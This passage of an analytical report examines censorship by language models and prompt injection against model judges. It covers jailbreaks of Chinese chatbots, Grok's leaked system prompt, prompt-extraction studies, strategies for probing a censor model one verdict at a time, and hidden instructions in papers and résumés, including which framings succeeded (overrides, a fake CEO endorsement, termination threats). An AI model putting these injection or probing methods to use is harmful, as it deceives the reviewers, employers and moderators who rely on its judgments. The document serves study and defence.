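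| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 62.7% | 51.8% | unclear |

The attack lowered the refusal rate for three models and raised it for four. The falls overstate the attack's success. After the attack, 88 percent of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B were failures, so it did more to disrupt the model's output than to produce answers. Only Llama 3.3 70B gave more full answers than before, by less than four percentage points. The figures for GPT-4o after the attack don't add up to 100 percent, and two of them are identical to Qwen's, which looks like a copying error. GPT-4o's true refusal rate may be nearer 58 percent.

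A likely reason for the rises is that the models had learned to recognise this sort of scenario as a trick. The researchers themselves emphasise the conflict between the user's instructions and the safety rules, which would also explain why partial refusals became more common in most of the models.

These results are weak evidence about Chinese censorship. The DeepSeek model in the table is the distilled Llama 70B version, which censored only 0.15 percent of R1's prompts in the tests by Naseh and colleagues, so its refusals probably have more to do with Meta's Llama than with Chinese law. Naseh and colleagues also examined what appears to be the same collection of China-related questions and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 percent of them, because many are requests for something harmful. A refusal in this test may therefore be ordinary caution. All seven models are also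 old now, and none of the tests included a separate filter on the answers.

### How the two layers fail

Refusals learned in training depend on a question's wording as well as its subject. When Yadav and colleagues asked the models only whether they could answer questions about the same topics, Qwen's refusal rate fell from 39 to 5 percent and GPT-4o's from 37 to 7 percent. A keyword filter that matched the topic's name would have blocked both kinds of question.

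The model uses the same learned behaviour to follow instructions and to refuse them, so an attacker can use instructions to counter its refusals. The result varies by chance, so trying again may be enough. In tests by Ablove and colleagues, a question that drew a stock refusal did so in only three runs out of five on average. A word list gives the same result every time, so repeating a blocked message doesn't help, but a spelling missing from the list will get through every time until the company adds it.

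Companies can also fix a filter faster than they can retrain a model. If a scandal breaks about an official, someone can add his name to the filter's list the same day, while teaching the model to refuse questions about him requires new examples and more training. Even if the model's training data doesn't cover the scandal, the model may find the story through web search.

A filter on a company's servers applies only to the company's own service. Anyone who downloads the model avoids the filter but still gets the trained refusals, which they can try to remove with further training. The American company Perplexity did this with R1, using 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics. Naseh and colleagues tested Perplexity's version with their 10,030 prompts and found no trace of R1's usual censorship.

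Users who see an error message know that something is missing, but they may not notice censorship that was trained into a model's answers. In Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Someone who had never heard of him might believe it. Models also generate false claims about people who are poorly covered in their training data, so a false answer isn't proof of deliberate censorship. But about 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models.

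It can be hard to tell from outside which layer has failed. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and they guess that inscriptions praising Mao near the site triggered the refusal. Either a word list or an overcautious model could have produced that false positive.

Users who experiment with the filters can lose access, because the standard tells companies to suspend service to people who repeatedly enter forbidden material. Bit Wise reports that Chinese chatbots usually close a conversation after a refusal, and Pan and Xu saw Ernie Bot erase a whole conversation from the chat history. Many Chinese chatbots require a phone number for registration, and a Chinese number is tied to the owner's identity card, so a suspended user can't easily register again under another name.

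### Whether language models now do the filtering

The tests of the filters date from March 2025, when the services were already changing. Baidu-Chat, for example, began to offer DeepSeek's models. The study therefore can't show whether any of the five companies has since started using a language model to check questions or answers. The standard would allow it, since "other means" covers almost anything.

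The regulator has encouraged filters that judge meaning. In a report on a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, which Pan and Xu quote, the regulator said that the companies 360 and DeepInsight had improved their "semantic recognition models" to block political and pornographic content more accurately. Neither company runs one of the five services, and the phrase could equally refer to a small classifier or a language model with a policy prompt.

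A language model may be too slow to run every check, because the filter has to keep up with an answer as it appears. A company could instead use a keyword list to flag suspicious conversations and a language model to decide which of them to remove. This would reduce false positives, such as the removal of an innocent question about who leads the country.

It would also make prompt injection relevant again. If the language model read the whole conversation, the user could put an instruction to it in the original question. If it read only the answer, the user would have to get the chatbot to repeat the instruction there. Either way, the injection could at best get a conversation that the keyword list had flagged past the filter, because a question that the list blocked outright would never reach the language model.

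## Grok's leaked instructions, and what a silent censor can reveal

When a filter on a Chinese chatbot removes an answer, the user gets an apology and has to guess the rule behind it. In February 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, printed its rule for users. Whether an author can get a censor model's rules in the same way depends mainly on how much of the model's answer he can see.

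### An instruction about Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 that month, and Musk described it as "maximally truth-seeking". Within days it was calling Musk himself the biggest purveyor of misinformation, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). Over the weekend of February 22, users noticed a change. One of them asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X, Musk's social network, and told it to print the instructions it followed in finding an answer, eWeek reports. Grok's list included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat credits screenshots of the instruction to a user called Wyatt Walls, who posts about AI and law.

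Other users found the instruction without asking for it. Grok 3 had a "Think" setting, which displayed the model's reasoning before its answer. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* reports that this reasoning referred to an explicit instruction not to mention Trump or Musk, and that TechCrunch got the same result once. That would be stricter than the rule in the screenshots, which only restricted Grok's sources. The screenshots are better evidence for the wording, because xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed it.

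According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), Babuschkin said that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", that Musk was not involved, and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. Nobody outside the company has confirmed his account of who did it and why. The reversal is easier to check, and when Nolan asked Grok the same question, it answered that Musk amplifies disinformation.

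Grok is a chatbot, but the instruction gave it a censor's task of judging each page that a search returned and disregarding those that accused Musk or Trump. It did this poorly, and Walls briefly got it to criticise both men while the instruction was in place. Telling a model to ignore certain web pages does not remove what it learned about the two men in training.

By April 13, 2025, Grok had become more cautious again. The Decoder found that both Grok 2 and Grok 3 now called the question of the biggest spreader inconclusive, however the journalists phrased it. It took this consistency as a sign of a deliberate change. No leaked instruction explains the change. If xAI made it by training the model, as Chinese companies do with refusals, there may be no instruction to extract.

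### Why asking was enough

A chatbot can copy from any part of its token sequence, including the company's standing instructions, or *system prompt*. Because Grok answers in free text, its replies could contain the whole prompt, and so could its displayed reasoning. Users did not need prompt injection because they could ask for the prompt directly in their own messages.

The prompt contained an instruction never to display it, which The Decoder cites against Babuschkin's claim that xAI kept its prompts open. Babuschkin replied that the line only prevented Grok from including its instructions in answers by accident. In a post he later deleted, he also wrote, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason". He may have been right about the intention, but a company that wanted secrecy could hardly rely on such a line, since Grok printed its instructions anyway.

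### What xAI has published since

On May 14, 2025, somebody at xAI made another unauthorised change, this time to the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X, which led Grok to make racially charged statements. xAI said that the change had bypassed its review process, promised stricter controls, and published its system prompts on GitHub. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) notes that Anthropic had been publishing the prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024, although Neowin called xAI's release a first for a leading AI company.

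The published prompts soon turned out to be incomplete. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, which xAI blamed on an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Simon Willison writes that he looked for the instruction in the published history and did not find it. He concluded that updating the collection by hand was inadequate and that xAI should publish each new prompt automatically.

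The same month, users discovered that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison reports that xAI added a line to the published prompt requiring "independent analysis" not based on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The correction was public, but people outside xAI could not verify that Grok was using the published prompt.

In November 2025, xAI's collection of published prompts covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the reply account on X, a feature that explains posts, and text that xAI adds to requests from outside developers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, found no comparable disclosure from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, though it misdates the February incident by a year. xAI may have stopped updating the collection after November. In about May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts by xai-org*,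 an automated listing, showed the last change as six months old, and in 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI company that publishes the prompts of its chat products.

### Extracting a prompt and checking it

Researchers were studying prompt extraction, or "prompt leaking", in 2022. The best-known early case came a few months later, when Microsoft released Bing Chat and a user got it to reveal its rules. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Rossi, Michel and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the chatbot disclosed its internal name, Sydney, and the rule against disclosing that name.

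System prompts remained easy to extract in later tests. *Just Ask* (2026) used software agents to try to obtain the system prompts of leading models. The agents succeeded on the first attempt with 85 percent of the models, in two or three attempts with another 7 percent, and in four or more with 7 percent. The models tested were chatbots and coding assistants, which answer at length.

A model asked for its instructions can also make some up, and an invented prompt may look as convincing as a real one. The usual check is to ask repeatedly in different ways. When OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT in 2025, Willison tried several approaches, got the same text each time, and concluded that it was probably real. The check can fail if the model invents the same text every time.

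Details that a model could not have guessed are better evidence. GPT-5 correctly gave the current date when accessed through the developer interface. It could not have learned the date in training, so some hidden text must have supplied it. Another user then extracted a prompt containing the odd word "oververbosity", with its level set to 3. Willison couldn't repeat the extraction, but he found the same word in earlier ChatGPT leaks. When he asked GPT-5 for its oververbosity setting, it answered about 3 out of 10.

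*Just Ask* compared the prompt it had extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast with the official copy on GitHub and measured a semantic similarity of 0.89, on a scale where 1 would mean the same content. This is encouraging, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, xAI's prompts had been public for months, so the model might have reproduced a version it had seen in training or found online. Willison raised the same possibility about Grok 4 Heavy, whose supposed prompt may have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a search. Second, similarity is a poor measure of whether a particular sentence is present. The instruction about Musk and Trump was the sentence people cared about, but it was only about ten words long. Leaving it out of a thousand-word prompt would barely lower the score.

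The study had a stronger comparison for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, because other people had recovered its prompts from the program's files. The study also noted that the extracted prompts follow a structure known from published research, but a model inventing a prompt would probably imitate that structure too.

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) argues that earlier tests were too simple for current systems, which have longer prompts and more safeguards around the model. It proposes also judging an extracted prompt by whether it helps with a later attack, such as prompt injection. This measure suits an author trying to get a text past a censor model, who needs only the relevant rule to be accurate.

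Operators can screen for these requests. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a classifier that scores each message from 0 to 1 for the risk that it is an extraction attempt. It catches naive requests made in a single message but does worse when an attacker adapts over several messages.

### Exposing bots in public

Some people who suspect that a language model runs an account reply to its political posts with an instruction override and a request for something silly. If the account complies, everyone reading the thread can see that it is automated. Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026), in *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, present this as a peaceful way for ordinary users to resist propaganda, since it exposes the speaker without deleting anything.

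The famous example is a screenshot in which an account with a Russian flag posts propaganda about the war in Ukraine and then supplies a cupcake recipe. Day and colleagues reproduce it but mark it as unverified. Such accounts do exist. OpenAI reported in 2024 that it had caught five operations using its models to influence opinion, two of them Russian. But a screenshot is easy to fake, and a person could have posted the recipe as a joke.

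Like the Grok leak, the trick depends on the model's output being visible. A bot publishes whatever its model writes, so anyone who can change that text can see the result, unless the operator checks replies before they go out. The paper includes no test of how often the trick works. Day and colleagues warn that, as models improve, a bot may resist the override and then pass as human. Ignoring the request for cupcakes is therefore weak evidence that an account is human.

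### One bit per verdict

A censor model that only publishes or blocks reveals much less to an author. Each verdict is one *bit*, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. Ten verdicts can come out in at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different ways, so they can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, however the injection is worded.

Learning one bit per submission is enough for some purposes. Suppose a website blocks an essay of 64 sentences because exactly one of them breaks a rule. The writer submits the first 32 sentences alone. If the site blocks them, the offending sentence is among them; otherwise it is in the other 32. The writer then submits half of the group that contains it, and keeps halving until one sentence is left. This takes six submissions, because 2⁶ is 64. The writer never gives the model any instructions, so the method works equally well on a keyword list.

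The method needs consistent verdicts. If the censor model gives the wrong verdict one time in ten, at random, the chance that all six verdicts are right is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. Submitting each piece three times and taking the majority verdict raises the chance to about 84 percent but requires 18 submissions. Halving also fails if no single sentence triggers the objection. GPT-4 objected to Chernyshevsky's commune of seamstresses, and a model might well pass every sentence of such a passage if each were submitted separately.

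Even when halving succeeds, it shows the author which sentence offends but not why. He would need far more verdicts to recover the rule itself. Ordinary prose is predictable, since a reader who sees "electio" knows what comes next, and a common rough estimate is that each character adds about one bit of new information. By that estimate, a policy prompt of 3,000 characters contains about 3,000 bits, and an author who gets one bit per submission would need about 3,000 submissions.

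That estimate assumes that the censor always follows the author's instructions. The author would put a yes-or-no question about the prompt in each text and ask the model to block the text for yes and publish it for no. The model would have to comply 3,000 times and answer correctly each time, which is doubtful for questions about individual characters. At 20 submissions a day, the work would take 150 days, and the operator might rewrite the prompt in the meantime.

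An author with that much control over the model wouldn't need to know the rule to get his essay published, because he could order the model to publish it. Only someone who wanted to expose the rule, such as a journalist, would still have a reason to extract it. That person would be more likely to find it through an unsecured database, like the one that exposed the Chinese sorting prompt, or a lawsuit, like the one that exposed the question about diversity grants.

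The number of submissions falls quickly if the author can see more of the answer:

| What the author sees | Most that one answer can carry | Submissions for a 3,000-character rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish or block | 1 bit | 3,000 |
| One of 38 categories | 5.2 bits | about 570 |
| A reason of 120 characters | about 120 bits | 25 |
| A free-text answer of any length | the whole rule | 1 |

The Chinese sorting prompt also had 38 categories, and the grant review also had a 120-character limit, but the writers in those two cases saw none of the output.

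### Learning the rule from its effects

Most authors don't need the exact wording of the instructions. Someone who wants to know whether a site forbids criticism of the mayor can submit a mild example and see whether it appears. Twenty well-chosen tests could in principle identify one rule among about a million candidates, but real tests are rarely so well chosen, and the author has to think of the right candidates first.

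Software can do this kind of inference with chatbots. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* describes an earlier method, output2prompt, that reconstructs a system prompt from a model's responses to a fixed set of inputs. Those responses contain far more text than a censor model's verdicts. Software could still learn from verdicts alone to predict which posts the model will block, without recovering its instructions. These predictions may be more useful than the prompt to someone writing posts, because they would include the model's mistakes.

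Response times can also reveal how the censor handled a text. If most verdicts arrive within a second and a few take an hour, the slow ones have probably gone to a person. A writer whose text is delayed then learns that it was borderline, even if the site eventually publishes it.

### Reasons, appeals, delays and real names

If the model explains a removal in its own words, as Grok wrote its answers, the explanation can disclose the whole rule. A reason chosen from a short list, such as "campaigning" or "insult", adds only a few bits of information but still helps an honest author correct the text. An operator who publishes the full rule removes the motive for extracting it.

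Appeals add a second verdict, often from a person. If that person restores the post, the author learns that the model misread the rule, which he couldn't have learned from the model's verdicts alone. He may also get an explanation. But the reviewer would also see any planted instruction, so an appeal is much more useful to someone testing halves of an ordinary essay than to someone injecting commands.

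Some platforms may publish everything immediately and delete the offending posts later. If deletion takes a day, finding one offending sentence among 64 by halving takes six days, because each test depends on the result of the last. The author can get the answer in one day by numbering the sentences from 0 to 63 in six-digit binary and making six posts on the same day. The first post contains every sentence whose number has a 1 in the first place, the second every sentence with a 1 in the second place, and so on. The next day, he reads each deleted post as a 1 and each surviving post as a 0, which gives him the number of the offending sentence. This fails if a reader's complaint caused one of the deletions. A platform can also hide a post from everyone except its author, who then can't tell that it was hidden unless he checks from another account. But a post that stays up for a day may already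 have reached the people it was written for.

Each attempt is riskier when accounts are tied to real names. Finding one sentence among 64 takes six submissions, about three of which will be blocked. Recovering a 3,000-character rule will lead to about 1,500 blocks. If a platform suspends an account after five blocked posts, reading the whole rule would use up 300 accounts. Where each account requires an identity card, that means 300 people willing to have their names in the records. Sharing the work lowers the risk for each person, but hundreds of accounts posting odd questions addressed to a machine would be easy to notice.

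A person who fears a block more than a delay can instead submit the essay one sentence at a time and stop at the first block. He may need up to 63 submissions, but he will have at most one violation on his record.

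## Hidden instructions to AI reviewers of papers and job applications

Some researchers and job applicants have planted instructions in their papers and résumés asking for a favourable verdict. These are the best-documented attempts by ordinary authors to instruct a model that judges their text. They differ from submitting an essay piece by piece to find the offending sentence, which gives the model no instructions.

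Researchers and job applicants who hid instructions to AI reviewers were in a similar position to censored writers, because a gatekeeper read their words and decided whether their work went any further. Like people posting on a social network, many of them could not know whether the gatekeeper was a model. But they wanted a high score, not just the permission a censored writer needs. They also controlled the formatting of their documents, so they could hide a sentence from people that software could still read.

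### Concealed requests in research papers

In peer review, researchers judge each other's papers, usually anonymously, and advise a conference or journal whether to accept them. Some reviewers hand this work to a chatbot. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Nature* survey in which more than half of researchers used AI tools while reviewing, often against the rules. When a chatbot does the reviewing, the reviewer's request serves as the policy prompt and the chatbot's score is the verdict.

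Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) revealed that 17 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before formal review, contained hidden instructions to AI tools. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University. Most of the papers were in computer science. The instructions were one to three sentences long and hidden in white text or an extremely small font. They told the AI tools to praise the paper, leave out its weaknesses or recommend accepting it.

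*Nature* separately found 18 such papers, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The number of institutions is probably higher than Nikkei Asia's because *Nature* counted all authors and Nikkei Asia counted only lead authors. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also found 18 by searching the web for typical phrases. Twelve of these contained an instruction override. Three had a longer outline of the strengths the model should praise and the trivial faults it should admit.

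Many of the instructions were identical or nearly identical, from which Lin infers that authors copied them from one another. The practice may have begun in November 2024, when Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at the chip company Nvidia, suggested on social media that authors who got harsh reviews from language models could hide instructions for the model in their papers.

These counts are minimums, because a search for known phrases misses any other wording, and an author can hide an instruction in the copy sent to a conference but leave it out of the public one. Lin found no cases on four similar websites for other sciences, so the practice may have been mostly limited to people who knew how language models work.

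### Self-defence or bribery

A KAIST professor who co-wrote one of the papers told Nikkei Asia that the hidden text was "inappropriate" and that he and his colleagues would withdraw the paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A Waseda professor defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI where conferences forbid it. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes an author who began hiding instructions after receiving what looked like a machine-written review. That reviewer had recommended rejection and ignored follow-up questions, while the other two reviewers leaned towards acceptance.

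The defence that the hidden sentence is a trap for reviewers who use AI is somewhat plausible, since the sentence does nothing if the reviewer obeys the rules and reads the paper himself. But Lin points out that a real trap would contain a neutral or absurd instruction, such as a request to review some other paper, whereas all the instructions he found favoured the author. A request for praise is also a poor trap because a human reviewer might also write a glowing review.

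ICML also rejected the defence. In a statement added to its *Publication Ethics* on July 11, 2025, the conference called a hidden request for a favourable review scientific misconduct, even though it had forbidden its reviewers to use language models. It compared the request to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one.

### What the instructions did to the scores

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested how much such a request can change a model's review. He took 1,000 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), converted them to plain text and had ten models review them. In his policy prompt, he told the models that the conference accepted fewer than a quarter of papers. He tested each paper with no injection, with a short line before the text calling the paper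 very good and asking for high scores, and with the opposite line. Neither line included an instruction to ignore anything.

The table shows the share of papers that six of the models rated as at least a borderline acceptance. Human reviewers had given such ratings 43 percent of the time.

| Model | No injection | Injection asking for high scores | Injection asking for low scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
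| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Llama, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 32B hardly reacted to the hidden instructions. But in 56 to 70 percent of their reviews, they gave ratings that were not on the conference's scale, such as a 4. They ignored the reviewer's instructions as well as the author's, so they would have been of little use to a careless reviewer. Keuper suggests that the ability to follow instructions precisely may make a model easier to manipulate.

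Other tests found much weaker effects. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) had a model review 1,441 papers with a planted request for praise. The average rating rose by only about 0.35 points, to 7.21, and the reviews discussed almost exactly the same topics as those written without the request. *Publish to Perish* (2025) took instructions that real authors had hidden, added them to two papers that ICLR had rejected, and gave each paper to GPT-4o five times. The model still mentioned weaknesses, and its reviews were positive with or without the injection.

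The models' leniency before any injection explains much of this conflict. A request for praise can't do much to a model that already praises nearly everything. If Keuper had tested only the favourable injection, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have moved by six percentage points and looked fairly robust. The unfavourable injection took it from 94 percent to zero, which shows that the injected line controlled the verdict. Someone whose post a censor would otherwise block is closer to the authors whom GPT-5-mini would have rejected, because an injection has room to change the verdict.

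*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* found that instructions had more influence at the beginning of a document, and Keuper put his line directly before the paper. The reviewer's own request can also counteract an injection. In Lin's test with Google's Gemini, hidden instructions had no effect when he explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments.

Li and colleagues avoided the problem of generous models by measuring the effect only on papers that a model had rated below 8 out of 10 without an injection. They used 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large AI conference, and 12 models from five developers. Their instruction override, hidden at the top of each paper, raised the ratings of a substantial fraction of these papers to 8 or more, though the effect varied sharply between model families. An instruction this crude therefore still worked on some models in 2026, despite the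 publicity of the year before.

### Whether the model receives the hidden text

A model can only follow hidden text that reaches it. Reviewers normally upload a PDF, which software converts into a form the model can process. Software that copies the text stored in the file includes hidden text whatever its colour or size, but software that recognises letters from an image of the page misses white text on a white background.

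Keuper compared several such tools and found that ChatGPT's website and a common program for extracting text from PDFs both picked up white and tiny text, while Gemini's website did not. Gemini may therefore never have received Lin's hidden instructions, which is another possible explanation for his result. Keuper's main experiment could not fail this way because he added the injection after converting the papers.

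In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest form of the attack. They made PDF files containing one or two multiple-choice sums, such as 1 + 2. At the top, they put an instruction to skip the question and give a particular answer, written in white in some files and black in others. The sums were easy for all the models, so a wrong answer usually meant that the model had followed the instruction.

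GPT-4o followed the line in both colours, even when the line named a letter that was not among the options. DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly when the line was white but generally followed it when it was black. Three models that reason before answering, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, almost always got the sums right when the line was white. When it was black, o3 still answered most questions correctly, but the other two followed the line on a true-or-false question.

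DeepSeek's two models obeyed a sentence in black text and ignored the same sentence in white, probably because they never received the white one. Extracted text has no colour, so they could not have told the two versions apart. For these two models, this explanation is simpler and fits better than Guo and colleagues' description of the reasoning models as robust to white text. The black version is therefore the fairer test of the models, and it is also closer to a public post, where everyone can see the instruction.

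When the researchers also asked the models to ignore any instructions in the file that led to wrong answers, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly whatever the colour of the line, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still followed the black line in the true-or-false test. The experiment used only four very short question sheets, so it can show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed on longer texts.

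### Injected résumés

Job applicants have hidden instructions for the same reason as the researchers. Akdemir and Levy, who work at the job site Indeed, published about a dozen examples from real résumés on the site in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (2025). Most told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and call the applicant an excellent candidate. Some addressed ChatGPT by name, and one also told the model to accept no further instructions that would overrule it. Every applicant used very small white text. Many of the phrases circulated widely online as ways to beat automated screening.

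Indeed was considering using language models to compare a résumé with each of an employer's criteria and give each a label from 0 to 4, where 0 means that nothing in the résumé suggests the applicant meets the criterion. Akdemir and Levy wrote ten injections with the help of another model, put each into résumés three times under a heading that made it look like official evaluation instructions, and counted how many zeros disappeared. They tested the injections on five OpenAI models with 24 combinations of prompt and answer format, for a total of 1,200 experiments. Each experiment covered 50 job-applicant pairs, with 485 criteria in all.

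| Model | Experiments in which the injection worked | With the weakest prompt | With the best prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 0.8% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.6% | 40% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 60% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 48.7% | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52.1% | 100% | 0% |

The most resistant model, o4-mini, reasons before answering, as Robert Miles recommended for the vetting model of 2022. It also follows instructions well, so Keuper's suggestion that this ability makes models vulnerable can't be the whole explanation. The two smaller GPT-4.1 models failed most often.

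The percentages are shares of experiments, not of résumés. Akdemir and Levy counted an injection as successful only if the drop in zeros was statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. If they corrected for all 1,200, an injection had to remove roughly a third of the zeros to count. A few applicants may therefore have gained from their hidden text even where the result was 0 percent.

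Success rates varied widely with the kind of injection. A plain override that declared the applicant qualified for everything worked in 17 percent of experiments. The most successful injection, at 47 percent, combined an override with a story that the head of the company had already chosen the applicant and needed a good evaluation for the file. Injections that posed as a system test or threatened the model with termination worked in 38 to 39 percent. Appeals to pity generally did worse, and one about the applicant's charity work succeeded in 8 percent.

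When the prompt contained no warning, attacks worked about equally often wherever the developers put the résumé. With the ordinary answer format, they worked in 50 percent of experiments when the résumé was part of the system message, 52 percent when it was a user message, and 54 percent when it arrived as tool output. This fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues described.

The best prompt put the résumé in a user message, marked its beginning and end as untrusted, and stated immediately before and after it that the applicant was trying to manipulate the evaluation. This cut the attacks' success rate to 4 percent, and the only attacks that succeeded were against GPT-4.1 nano. Most of the models labelled honest résumés much as before when told that every one contained an attack. Only o4-mini was affected, and it sometimes refused to answer. This suggests that an operator could give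 the warning without first detecting an attack, which Akdemir and Levy had assumed would be necessary. A censor could likewise tell its model to treat every post as an attempt at manipulation. Akdemir and Levy had not yet tested whether the warnings made the labels less accurate in other ways, and all their résumés and injections were in English.

### Discovery and its cost

A person looking at the page won't notice hidden text, but anyone who suspects it can find it easily. Selecting the text with a mouse reveals white letters. Many authors on arXiv also upload the source files for their PDFs. The Blog of the APA explains that anyone can download these files and read the commands that made a sentence white and nearly microscopic.

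An operator can automate the search by extracting the text stored in a document, recognising the text in an image of each page, and comparing the two, as Lin recommends. A sentence that appears only in the stored text is invisible to readers. The comparison should also catch the doctored font that Li and colleagues used, which displays something ordinary, such as a copyright notice, where the file contains an instruction. Alternatively, the operator can give the model only the text recognised from the images. The model then reads what a person would read, although the text may contain recognition errors, especially in equations and tables.

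Once people knew to look for hidden instructions, they could easily identify the authors, whose names were on the papers. Smithsonian magazine reports that several authors withdrew their papers from conferences or asked arXiv to remove them. ICML found a handful of cases among papers it had already accepted for 2025. It let those papers stand because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel, but it reported them to its board.

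The penalties have since become much harsher. ICML's 2026 rules, *Peer-review Ethics*, forbid any attempt at prompt injection and allow the organisers to reject every paper by an author involved, even if some co-authors did not know. The organisers may also give offenders' names to other conferences and journals that ask. An author with four papers under review would risk all four to improve the chances of one, and the injection would help only if a reviewer used a model that received the text and followed it.

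Indeed is more lenient. Akdemir and Levy note that an applicant may be desperate, or may have used a résumé service that added the instruction without permission, so they would rather make the attack fail than punish it. They consider it unethical to hide the text from human readers or try to impose one's preferences on the system, but they think an applicant may ask for a fair evaluation in words that both people and models can read.

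### When the organisers planted the instructions

Conference organisers have used the same technique against reviewers. For ICML 2026, they hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. Software chose each paper's two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). The chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident.

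The conference had divided its reviewers into a group allowed to use language models for limited purposes and a group that had agreed not to use them at all. In the second group, the organisers found signs of language model use in 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1 percent of all reviews. They checked each case by hand and deleted the reviews. Many of these reviewers had also submitted papers, and the organisers rejected 497 papers as a result. They estimated the probability of having wrongly flagged even one review at 0.0001.

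These reviews are good evidence that planted instructions can work outside a laboratory. The reviewers had copied the models' text without noticing the odd phrases, so human involvement did not stop the injection. In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 percent of the time. However, the same models might follow a request for a high score less often, because it is more suspicious than a request to include two harmless phrases. News of the trap was also public for almost the whole review period, so careful offenders could have removed the instruction.

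NeurIPS adopted the method for its 2026 conference. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer sometimes converts papers to Word documents for reviewing, which made the hidden text visible. He initially rejected the first paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction, but changed his mind when he found a hidden instruction in a second paper too. Auer said such a trap "presumes bad faith" and damages the trust between organisers and reviewers. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, said researchers there had overwhelmingly supported it. The NeurIPS committee told reviewers who noticed the instructions not to penalise individual papers.

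Auer's mistake shows that people may blame an author for an instruction that someone else added. If a censor model read a post together with its replies, an opponent could put an instruction in a reply to get the post blocked. Keuper's unfavourable injections suggest that some models would follow it.

### Why this is harder in a public post

The researchers and applicants relied on software reading text in a document that people couldn't see. This is much harder to do in an ordinary social network post, because the platform chooses the font, size and colour. The user can't make a sentence white to hide it, so an instruction to the censor model is visible to everyone who reads the post, including a human censor.

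An instruction to the model is also easier to notice in a short post than in a long paper. A tired reviewer might overlook a strange line on the thirtieth page of a paper, but a reader is unlikely to miss one in a post of three sentences. A post that succeeds also attracts more readers, any of whom may report it or make fun of the instruction.

Li and colleagues mention authors who used characters that take up no visible space to hide instructions in papers. Such characters could in principle also hide instructions in a post, but a platform can delete the characters before the model receives the text, or treat their presence as a reason to examine the post more closely. Attachments and linked web pages give an author more control over formatting, but this only helps if the censor model opens them.

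The tests with black text showed that a visible instruction can still succeed where no person checks the model's verdicts. But someone may notice it later. Lin found the instructions that researchers had left in public files using only a search engine, and a platform can search its own archive just as easily.

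## Tests of injected instructions on model judges, and the defences

The AI reviewers and résumé screeners are examples of *LLM-as-a-judge*, the use of a language model to evaluate text. Developers mostly use such judges on the output of other models, for instance to rank chatbots or to produce scores for training a new model. Researchers have attacked these judges far more systematically than they have attacked censor models.

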